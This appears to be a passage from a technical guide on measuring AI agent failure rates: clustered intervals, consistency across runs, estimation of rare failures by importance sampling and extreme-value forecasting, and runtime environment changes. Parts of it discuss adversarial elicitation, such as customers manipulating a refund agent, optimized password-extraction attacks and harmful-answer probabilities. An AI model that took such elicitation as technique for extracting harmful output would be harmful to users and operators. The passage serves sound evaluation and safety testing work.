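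The evaluation covered 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. It also estimated the difficulty of each question. Chemistry was harder for the language models than physics or biology, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models.

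The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of penguin data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the penguin task varied more between questions, and less between repeated attempts at the same question, than results on the logic task. Extra runs would therefore add less information on the penguin task.

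The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions. The difficulties must roughly follow the assumed curve, and there must be enough questions to estimate its width. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated company, had only eight tasks, so it used generalized estimating equations. This method accounts for clustering without estimating the curve's width, though eight clusters are few for this method too.

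Every interval for generalized accuracy also assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger population, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. In practice, people write benchmark questions on topics they know and discard some of them, and nobody can list the population these questions are supposed to represent. An evaluator who samples environments from a written test distribution can specify the population, because it is that distribution. Even a narrow interval applies only to that distribution, as *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, also stresses.

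### What zero failures show

If an agent fails in none of 3,000 episodes, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the agent never fails. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the failure rate is p and episodes are independent, that chance is (1 − p)^3,000. It falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, which is the upper 95% confidence bound. Dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives approximately the same bound, a shortcut called the rule of three.

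In a shop with 2,000 conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean two failures a day. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 episodes with no failures. A single failure in 3,000 episodes raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The bound applies to the mix as a whole. If the 3,000 episodes followed the shop's real shares, only about 30 of them would be manipulative requests, and 30 clean episodes give an upper bound of 9.5% for that stratum.

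Clustering weakens the result further. "No failures in 3,000 episodes" could describe 150 environments with 20 runs each. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation between runs in the same environment from these data, because every score is the same. The cautious choice is to count each environment once, which gives an upper bound of 3/150, or 2%, on the failure rate.

### Consistency across repeated runs

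Repeated runs of the same case do little to make the average more precise, but they show whether an agent handles that case consistently. The refund agent's 10% failure rate on manipulative requests could mean that one story in ten works every time, or that every story works one time in ten. If certain stories always work, engineers can look for them and block them. If every story sometimes works, a customer who tries the same story in ten separate chats has a 65% chance of getting at least one forbidden refund.

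*BARC-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, separates these cases by measuring the share of tasks on which an agent commits no violation in any of five attempts. The shop's agent would score 90% if one story in ten always worked and the rest never did, but 59% if every story worked one time in ten.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 *τ-bench* tasks. To measure consistency, they averaged (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The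 measure slightly overstates consistency, since with five runs an agent that passed every task half the time at random would average 0.2.

In a larger experiment, reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 episodes in total. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten runs was reported. Many papers claim improvements of two or three points from a single run.

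One of the agents, built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the last two figures would be 88% and 0.5%. The agent is therefore fairly predictable on many tasks and hard to predict on others, and the average score does not show which tasks are in each group. For this reason, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, recommends that evaluators report the variation on each task.

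Evaluators sometimes try to remove randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word. Rabanser and colleagues did so wherever the model allowed it and still found inconsistent results. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at zero as at the recommended settings, because of rounding and the way servers group requests. Changing the temperature can also affect an agent's performance. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Evaluators should test at the temperature the product will use.

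Five runs per task may be enough to estimate how consistently a system performs over many more runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to the spread of success rates across tasks, and its estimates from five runs closely tracked the results from 80 runs.

### Mistakes to look for in a review

Reused seeds make a sample look larger than it is. If a generator restarts from seed 1 with every batch, a test of 1,000 episodes may contain only 200 different environments. If results from the same environment have a correlation of 0.3, the test is worth about 455 independent episodes. If the harness also fixes the seed for the agent's own random choices, repeated runs in the same environment may be nearly identical, and the effective sample size drops toward 200. A reviewer should ask for the list of seeds, count the distinct ones, and check that none appear in the developers'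 tuning set.

Using the same seeds for two different agents is good practice because both face the same hard cases. The evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores in each environment and base the interval on those differences. Miller shows that this reduces the variance of the estimated difference whenever the agents tend to find the same questions hard. If their scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is halved.

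Dropping environments after seeing the results can bias the failure rate in either direction. Suppose the refund agent fails in 100 of 1,000 manipulative conversations, and the evaluator reads those 100 and discards 40 as unrealistic. The failure rate falls from 10% to 6.3%, but the evaluator never read the 900 passes, some of which were probably unrealistic too. The evaluator should write the exclusion rule before the test, apply it to both passes and failures, and report the result with and without the exclusions.

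*FIRE* (2026), a study of coding agents, sets a good example by replacing an attempt only if it ended before the model had a fair chance, under a rule fixed in advance, and by counting timeouts as failures. Sometimes a fault in the test is found only later. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because another team had found errors in them. They published a comparison with the full set, in which accuracy was significantly higher without the faulty tasks.

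A reviewer needs the failure rate p, the total number of episodes N and the number of distinct environments to check whether a confidence interval ignores clustering. If there are fewer environments than episodes and the standard error equals √(p(1 − p)/N), the evaluator has treated repeated runs as independent. Other kinds of clusters, such as several questions about one text or several scoring criteria applied to one episode, are easier to miss. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

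The design effect gives a quick correction, but in a borderline case the evaluator should use a cluster bootstrap. The evaluator draws whole environments at random, with replacement, from the test results, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an agent's stored notes, used both methods on 360 runs that covered 36 facts. The correlation was only 0.077, which gave a design effect of 1.69. The interval based on the design effect included zero and the bootstrap interval did not, so the choice of method decided whether the difference was significant. The researchers chose the bootstrap because it uses the statistic they actually calculated. They also found that a follow-up would need 164 runs per group, compared with 97 when clustering was ignored.

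## Estimating failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample

A failure that occurs once in 20,000 conversations will probably not appear in a test of 3,000, yet a shop with 2,000 conversations a day would see it about every ten days.

### The cost of direct sampling

Direct sampling means drawing a simple random sample and counting the failures. For a rare failure, the useful measure of precision is the relative error, which is the standard error divided by the failure rate p. With n episodes it is √((1 − p)/(pn)), or roughly 1/√(pn). Setting this equal to a desired relative error e and solving for n gives

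n ≈ 1/(p × e²)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of e therefore requires observing about 1/e² failures, or 100 failures for a relative error of 10%. That takes 10,000 episodes at a failure rate of 1%, and a billion at a rate of 1 in 10 million. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between a model that is right 99.9% of the time and one that is right 99.999% of the time. Measuring their error rates to within 10% would take about 100,000 episodes for the first model and 10 million for the second.

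Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, calculate that the US had one fatal crash per 99 million miles driven in 2013. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 10 billion miles to have 100 fatal crashes.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing dangerous environments more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. Let D be the test distribution and Q the distribution the evaluator actually draws from, called the sampler. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate by Q(e) leaves the sum unchanged:

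R = Σ D(e) × s(agent, e) = Σ Q(e) × [D(e)/Q(e)] × s(agent, e)

The second sum is an average over environments drawn from Q, so the evaluator can estimate it by drawing n environments from Q, running one episode in each, giving every failure the weight w(e) = D(e)/Q(e), adding up the weights and dividing by n. A failure in an environment that is 1,000 times more common under Q than under D counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

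This estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions of the test) if Q can produce every environment in which the agent might fail. Its precision depends on Q. If each environment either always or never causes a failure, the ideal sampler draws only failing environments, in the same proportions as D. Every weight then equals the failure rate, and one episode gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing the failure rate, but it is a useful target when choosing Q.

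Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of a real sampler into two parts:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + d/r]

Here r is the share of sampled episodes that fail, and d measures how unevenly the sampler boosts the different kinds of failure. If it makes them all more common by the same factor, d is zero. A sampler that boosts one kind of failure but not another can have a high r and still give a very poor estimate.

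### A rare trigger in the shop

Suppose the refund agent sometimes reads out another customer's address, but only when two customers with the same name both have open orders. Such a match occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000, and the agent then makes the mistake half the time, so the true rate is 5 in 100,000. (These numbers are again invented.)

The evaluator runs 1,000 episodes and gives each one a 50% chance of containing a shared name. Those environments have a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 episodes will fail, which gives an estimate of

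250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000

A quarter of the episodes fail, so r is 0.25, and all the failures have the same weight, so d is zero. The relative error is therefore √(3/1,000), or 5.5%. Direct sampling would need about 6.7 million episodes to reach the same relative error.

This method needs fewer episodes because the evaluator already knows how often the trigger occurs. If the evaluator assumes that shared names occur in 1 in 10,000 conversations but the true frequency is 1 in 3,000, the estimated failure rate is too low by a factor of 3.3, and running more episodes won't reveal the mistake. The frequency has to come from another source, such as the shop's records. Finding 100 cases would take about a million past conversations, but a program can search those without running the agent.

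Now suppose the agent can also reveal an address when a customer pastes in a forwarded email containing someone else's order number. This too occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000 and causes the failure half the time, but the evaluator hasn't thought of it. The true failure rate is now 10 in 100,000.

Only the 500 or so episodes without a shared name are likely to include such an email, and they include it no more often than real traffic does. The chance that at least one of them fails this way is about 500 × 0.00005, or 2.5%. About 39 of 40 such tests therefore miss the second route and give an estimate of 5 in 100,000, half the true rate, with the same low estimated relative error of 5.5%. In the other test, a single failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to 205 in 100,000, about 20 times the true rate. The average over all 40 tests is roughly right, so the estimate is still unbiased,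 but its true relative error is about 316%, the same as for 1,000 episodes of direct sampling.

Reporting the two halves of the test separately is more honest. The known trigger causes about 5 failures in 100,000 conversations. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary episodes without a failure show only that everything else causes fewer than about 600 in 100,000. Lowering that limit to 5 in 100,000 would take 60,000 ordinary episodes without a failure.

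### Learning a sampler with the cross-entropy method

The shop's evaluator chose the sampler by hand. When nobody knows which combinations of factors are dangerous, the cross-entropy method can learn a sampler from simulations. O'Kelly and colleagues used it to estimate how often a self-driving car comes dangerously close to a collision in the highway traffic they had modeled from recordings. They scored each simulation by its shortest time to collision, so that the search could learn from near misses before it had produced any real emergencies. In their first experiment, the target was a time below 0.14 seconds, and the method worked as follows:

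1. Draw 5,000 traffic situations from the current sampler, simulate them, and record the shortest time to collision in each.
2. Select the most dangerous 1%. Once the method reaches the target threshold, use that threshold instead.
3. Weight each selected situation by its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability under the current sampler, so that plausible dangers count for more than far-fetched ones.
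4. Move the sampler's settings toward the weighted average of the selected situations.
5. Repeat for 100 rounds and keep the sampler whose most dangerous 1% had the shortest times.
6. Draw a fresh sample of 100,000 situations from it and calculate the weighted failure rate.

The learned sampler boxed in the car under test and made the cars behind it drive about 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured time to collision, the search's score, from the center of the car, which gives side impacts lower values than front or rear ones.

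The researchers report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct sampling. For the 0.14-second threshold, the estimates were:

| Method | Simulations in the final sample | Dangerous events per million |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| Direct sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 ± 14.1 |

With the same number of samples, the cross-entropy estimate had about 40% of the variance of the direct estimate. The advantage disappeared for more common events. At a threshold of 0.20 seconds, which about 1 in 500 simulations crossed, the two methods had nearly the same standard error.

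The comparison also omits the 500,000 simulations used to learn the sampler. If the researchers had spent all 600,000 on direct sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. Learning a sampler can still be worthwhile when it takes fewer simulations. For a second driving system, which steered by camera and took about 15 times as long to simulate, the researchers used only 20 rounds of 1,000 simulations to learn the sampler. With final samples of 50,000, the standard error for the rarest event was 18 per million, compared with 46 for direct sampling.

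Zhao and colleagues had earlier reported much larger gains, of 2,000 to 20,000 times, for cars that cut in ahead of an automated one. They counted miles of real driving saved, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Their problem was also much simpler. They described a lane change by a speed, a gap and a time to collision, whereas O'Kelly and colleagues varied about 500 quantities, most of them settings of the simulated drivers. A weight is a ratio of probabilities over all these quantities together, so small differences in each can combine to make the weights very unequal. To prevent this, O'Kelly and colleagues let the sampler change the average driver only slightly.

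Adaptive multilevel splitting also uses near misses. It keeps the runs that come closest to failure, makes variations of them, and repeats. This breaks an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 into four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. This avoids calculating how probable each input was. However, the method samples from a fitted approximation of the activations, so its estimate is unbiased only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

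### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

When an agent either reveals an address or doesn't, a single run gives no obvious near misses to learn from. Repeated runs in the same environment can show how close the agent is to failing there, because it may fail once in 1,000 runs in one environment and once in a million in another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this probability the elicitation probability, defined as the probability that a model's output to a given query shows a given behavior. The paper uses elicitation probabilities to forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test in which no failure occurred.

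Their forecast concerns the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries. They first convert each test query's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the upper tail of these scores often has a simple shape. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

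log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n and solve, then convert the result back to a probability:

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the probability by a constant. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the constant is two-thirds. The highest probability among 10,000 queries should then be about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the highest among 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

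Evaluators can also use the forecast tail to estimate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, which may be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers measured the probability that the model under test would answer with a specific harmful sentence. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve (a log-normal model) to all the scores and extrapolated from it.

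| Measure | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of any failure, in orders of magnitude | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is imprecise. However, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of 10, so a minority of very large misses accounts for much of the average. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the extreme-value forecast's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the baseline's by only 0.08. The baseline's bell curve depends mostly on typical queries, and adding more of those provides little information about the worst ones.

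The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only a change in the number of queries, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. The test must also be large enough to include the worst kinds of query. In Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), models guarded a password against attempts to extract it, and 0.32% of the attempts were specially optimized attacks. A test of 44 attempts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. As with the shop's forwarded email, the line describes the common attempts well but isn't based on any of the rare ones.

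The same problem arises with real users' messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set. Earlier forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more often too high. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from the same instruction, while real users' prompts are more varied.

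Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst queries if the deployment is large enough. An evaluator therefore can't justify the forecast by showing that test and deployment traffic look alike on average. They address this by training the model so that its worst scores follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, but it required large sets of queries that included the rare attacks.

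### Sampling outputs from an altered model

The forecast needs the elicitation probability of each test query, which can take a lot of compute to measure. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can express the same harmful answer in many ways. The alternative is to sample many outputs and count the harmful ones, but these may be too rare to appear in the sample.

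The number of outputs the evaluator samples matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without special tricks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

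Importance sampling works for outputs as well as environments. The evaluator makes an altered version of the model that fails more often, samples outputs from it, and weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Since a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the weight is a product of ratios, one for each token, and small differences compound. If the altered model gives each token in a 200-token answer 5% less probability than the original does, the answer's weight is about 28,500.

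Angell and colleagues shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they mixed in the original model's predictions or switched back to the original model partway through the answer. They chose the settings with the cross-entropy method. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

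Iterative unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, instead trains the altered model's weights. It rewards the model for moving toward the failure and penalizes it for moving too far from the original. The researchers tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could establish independently. The most easily verified events included whether a particular token appears in the output. For events in this group rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. On the small model GPT-2, 128 outputs per estimate were enough to keep 95% of the estimates for these events accurate to within a factor of about 16. It is unclear how well this carries over to complex failures by large agents. The researchers also warn that the altered model may not cover failures that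 never appeared in a sample, even if the sample's importance weights are stable.

Another approach is to measure the failure rate in the altered model and extrapolate back to the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) does this by blending a model's predictions with those of a less safe variant. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) extends the idea to a model before and after safety training. The method finds how safety training changed the model's predictions, then shifts the earlier model's predictions in the opposite direction by an adjustable amount α. The safety-trained model is at α = −1, the earlier model is at α = 0, and failures become common at higher values.

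They then sample about 1,000 outputs at one such value, α*. The share that fail gives the failure rate there, P*. For each failed output, they also calculate how quickly its log-probability changes with α. The average over the failures is an estimate of s, the slope of the log failure rate, and the extrapolation is

P(α) = P* × exp[(α − α*) × s]

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α* = 4.5. With an invented slope of 1.6, the failure rate would be about 9 in 100,000 before safety training and 2 in 100,000 after it. Extrapolating this far magnifies errors in the slope. With a slope of 1.5, the rate after safety training would be 1.7 times as high.

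Extrapolation assumes that the log failure rate follows a straight line, but it doesn't require the altered model to produce the same failures as the original. Reweighting requires no straight line, but it can count only the failures that the altered model produces. The researchers calculated both estimates from the same outputs and compared them with direct counts from much larger samples. For five of their twelve results on longer programming tasks, the ratios of estimate to direct count were:

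| Direct count, per 100,000 | Share of real failures that the altered model also produced | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, reweighting gave about one-eightieth of the true rate, and its 95% interval was only 0.008 to 0.02 times that rate. In the second, one failure with a huge weight made the estimate 11 times too high. The shop's test with an unknown second route had the same two errors. Extrapolation was more accurate in both rows, but it gave one-eighth of the true rate in the third row and five times the true rate in the fourth. An evaluator can't know the share in the second column without the large direct sample that these methods are meant to replace. A large gap between the two estimates is still a useful sign that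 at least one of them is wrong.

In 37 of the 41 results, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. ALE mainly reduced the amount of labeling. On short pieces of code, it needed about a quarter as many labeled outputs as importance sampling with a cross-entropy search, but it generated nearly as many outputs in total. This helps if a person has to judge each output, but makes little difference if a program does.

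All these methods need access to the model's internals or token probabilities. They estimate the failure rate for the queries they are given, but users can word the same request in many ways. When Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request 25 times, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

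### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimating how likely rare events are from exploring what they look like. An adversarial search, which changes the environment until the agent fails, explores failures, so the number it finds is not an estimate of their rate in deployment.

Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures can find ones too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues add that worst-case tests may compare two designs unfairly, because the tests don't account for how often each worst case arises.

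Conversely, it may be possible to estimate a failure rate without finding a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for such methods because the space of possible inputs may be too large to search thoroughly. For example, the extreme-value forecast can predict failures in deployment even when every test query has passed. But it gives an engineer less information about the failure than a conversation in which the agent reveals an address.

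The two tasks are most useful together. Suppose a search finds the forwarded email that the shop's evaluator had overlooked. The evaluator looks up how often customers paste in such emails, then draws the shared name in a third of the episodes, the forwarded email in another third, and the shop's ordinary traffic in the rest, in case there is another route to failure that nobody has found. With the same 1,000 episodes, the evaluator can now estimate the full rate of 10 in 100,000 to within about 4.5%.

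## Choosing what changes and when

In the tests described so far, the evaluator fixes the environment before each episode begins. To test how an agent copes with change, the evaluator also has to decide which part of the environment changes, when it changes, and how much the agent can find out about the change.

### What can change

Wibowo and colleagues divide each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five components, any of which can change. They changed them one at a time in a simple game, in which an agent learns to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid. The refund agent could meet a change in each component as well:

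| Component | Change in the grid game | Change in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom | More customers write about opened items |
| Observation mechanism | The agent's view is off by one cell | The order tool's "order_date" field becomes "purchase_date" |
| Policy implementation | The program rounds the numbers that determine the agent's choice | The provider switches to a compressed copy of the model |
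| Transition dynamics | Obstacles start to move | Refunds over $50 wait for approval |
| Reward mechanism | Hitting an obstacle costs 1 point, not 10 | A refund on day 20 now counts as a failure |

"Policy" here has its reinforcement-learning meaning, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, not the shop's returns policy. A change to the implementation of the agent's policy alters the agent, not the environment, so the evaluator should repeat the test, as with a new harness. If the agent chooses the right action but something goes wrong afterwards, such as a tool call that never reaches the tool, the change is in the transition dynamics.

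One business decision can change several components. When the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, the agent reads different text and different refunds count as correct. If the payment tool also starts to reject late returns, the transition dynamics change too. If the agent then fails, it may have missed the new text or mishandled the rejection. The evaluator can find out which by making each change separately.

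Agents differ in which changes they handle well. Wibowo and colleagues trained agents with three standard learning methods, DQN, A2C and PPO, made each change after 250 episodes, and continued training for another 150. DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles, the change that harmed PPO most. The offset view caused sharp drops for DQN and A2C but only a small one for PPO. These results are averages of only five training runs, but they suggest that testing an agent on one change is a poor way to predict how it will handle another.

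### When the change happens

If a step is one action by the agent, such as a message or a tool call, the main schedules for a runtime change are:

| Schedule | Rule | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | A change every so many steps | The policy changes at every tenth step |
| Constant chance | The same probability of a change at each step | The order tool has a 2% chance of going offline at each step |
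| Progress trigger | A change when the agent reaches a certain point | The policy changes just after the agent reads it |
| Gradual mixing | The new version replaces the old in a growing share of cases | A new format appears in 10% of tool replies, then 50%, then all |
| Recurring change | Conditions switch back and forth | The refund tool goes offline every night |

A constant chance produces fewer changes than people tend to expect. With a probability p per step, the chance that an episode of n steps contains no change is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 2% chance and 30 steps, this is

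0.98³⁰ = 0.545

so about 55% of the episodes stay unchanged. Suppose the refund agent fails in 2% of conversations without a change and 40% of those with one (these numbers, like all the shop's, are invented). The test as a whole would show a failure rate of about 19%, less than half the rate in the conversations that changed.

Raising the chance to 9.5% per step would put a change in 95% of the episodes, but in half of them the first change would come by step 7, before the agent has done much that a change could disrupt. An evaluator who wants exactly one change per episode at an unpredictable time can more simply draw the step in advance, with every step equally likely. An episode that ends before its chosen step will still have no change.

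Scheduling changes by step count also favors fast agents. With the same 2% chance of a change at each step, an agent that finishes in 15 steps avoids any change in 74% of its episodes. Difficult conversations tend to be long, so episodes with a change are harder to begin with, and comparing them with unchanged episodes exaggerates the harm the change does. Running each episode both with and without the change avoids this bias.

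A progress trigger removes most of the dependence on an agent's speed, because the change comes at the same stage of the task for every agent. The evaluator can also find failures efficiently by placing the change where it does the most damage. But if the change is set to follow the agent's reading of the policy, an agent that never reads it won't set off the change, so the evaluator should report how often the trigger fired.

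With gradual mixing, what the evaluator needs to test depends on whether a single conversation can contain both versions. If each conversation uses only one, the overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates for the old and new versions, so testing those two is enough. If the format is chosen separately for each tool reply, an even mix puts both formats in 87.5% of conversations with four replies. The agent may fail in those conversations even if it handles each format perfectly on its own, so the evaluator needs to test the mixture itself.

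A recurring change tests whether the agent notices that earlier conditions have returned. An agent that keeps notes might tell customers all morning that the refund tool is offline because it was offline at 3 a.m. If the real tool goes down every night, the outages are part of normal operation and belong in the target distribution.

### A robot benchmark with static and runtime changes

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests robot arms in simulation under both kinds of change. It uses 40 tabletop tasks from the earlier LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many robot control models now complete over 90% of these tasks, but the scores are partly misleading because models still reached for the target object's usual place after the researchers moved it, and made nearly the same movements as before when the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless text.

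The benchmark has 22 static shifts and 20 runtime changes. Each runtime change has a trigger function that uses the episode's history to determine whether the change happens now. Separate settings determine what changes and for how long. The triggers are based on the phases of a task, such as approach, grasp, transport and placement. One change moves the target object while the arm is approaching it, and another moves the plate after the arm has picked up the bowl. A third holds the gripper open during the first grasp attempt and releases it once the arm has drawn back about 7 centimeters, so that the robot can try again. Other changes freeze the camera image, repeat an old command or reword the instruction.

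Combining the changes with the 40 tasks gave 1,648 valid test cases. The researchers checked them in six rounds. In each round, they ran a control model called π0.5 twice on every case and watched the videos to confirm that the change happened as planned and that the task was still possible. They watched 19,776 videos across the six rounds, corrected faulty cases, and removed combinations that could not work.

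They reserved eight tasks for evaluation and released the other 32 with their changes as training material. These eight are held out only from the new training material, since the existing models may have practiced the original versions. The researchers tested 17 models on them, including these four:

| Model | Success without a change | Average over static shifts | Average over runtime changes |
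|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

Runtime changes lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average across the 17 models, and by 16.7 to 32.5 points for individual models. The models' ranking also changed. FastWAM ranked second without a change, fifth under runtime changes and joint tenth under static shifts. The leaderboards have no confidence intervals, and eight tasks are a small sample, so small differences between models may not appear on other tasks.

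Static shifts lowered success by more, about 32 points on average, but they are not necessarily harder in general. The two lists contain different changes, and the averages don't reflect how often each change occurs in real use. One static shift, which delays the robot's actions or alters their timing, left 15 of the 17 models with success rates of 5% or less.

A fairer comparison uses pairs in which the same kind of change occurs either before or during the episode. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the plate or other receiving object was in a new position from the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the episode. With camera changes, it succeeded in only 6.3% of episodes when the change was present from the start, but in 60.8% when it came during the episode. One likely reason is that a camera change present from the start lasts for the whole episode, while one made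 during the episode starts later and may be temporary. Which version is harder also depends on the model. π0.5 succeeded more often when the receiving object moved during the episode (about 78%) than when it started in a new position (about 64%). An evaluator therefore can't infer the result of one version from the other.

Training on the changes can raise scores without making a robot robust in general. The researchers trained π0.5 on a mix of 800 ordinary demonstrations and 800 that included five kinds of change. On the held-out tasks, its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a changed camera. When developers have trained on the kinds of change in a test, the evaluator should add some that they haven't seen.

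### Three designs for language agents

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) scheduled changes at fixed intervals. A language model agent moves through a small grid, sees only the 25 cells around it, and has to collect three keys and leave through a door. Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliable the agent's actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the agent jumps to a fixed landing cell. After 100 steps, its moves fail more often and looking around uses more energy.

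The best model completed 50% of the games on a 6-by-6 grid and 38% on a 10-by-10 grid, and no model led on every size. Each result comes from 50 games and has a standard error of about 7 points, so the top three models' scores on the smallest grid (48%, 50% and 48%) are indistinguishable.

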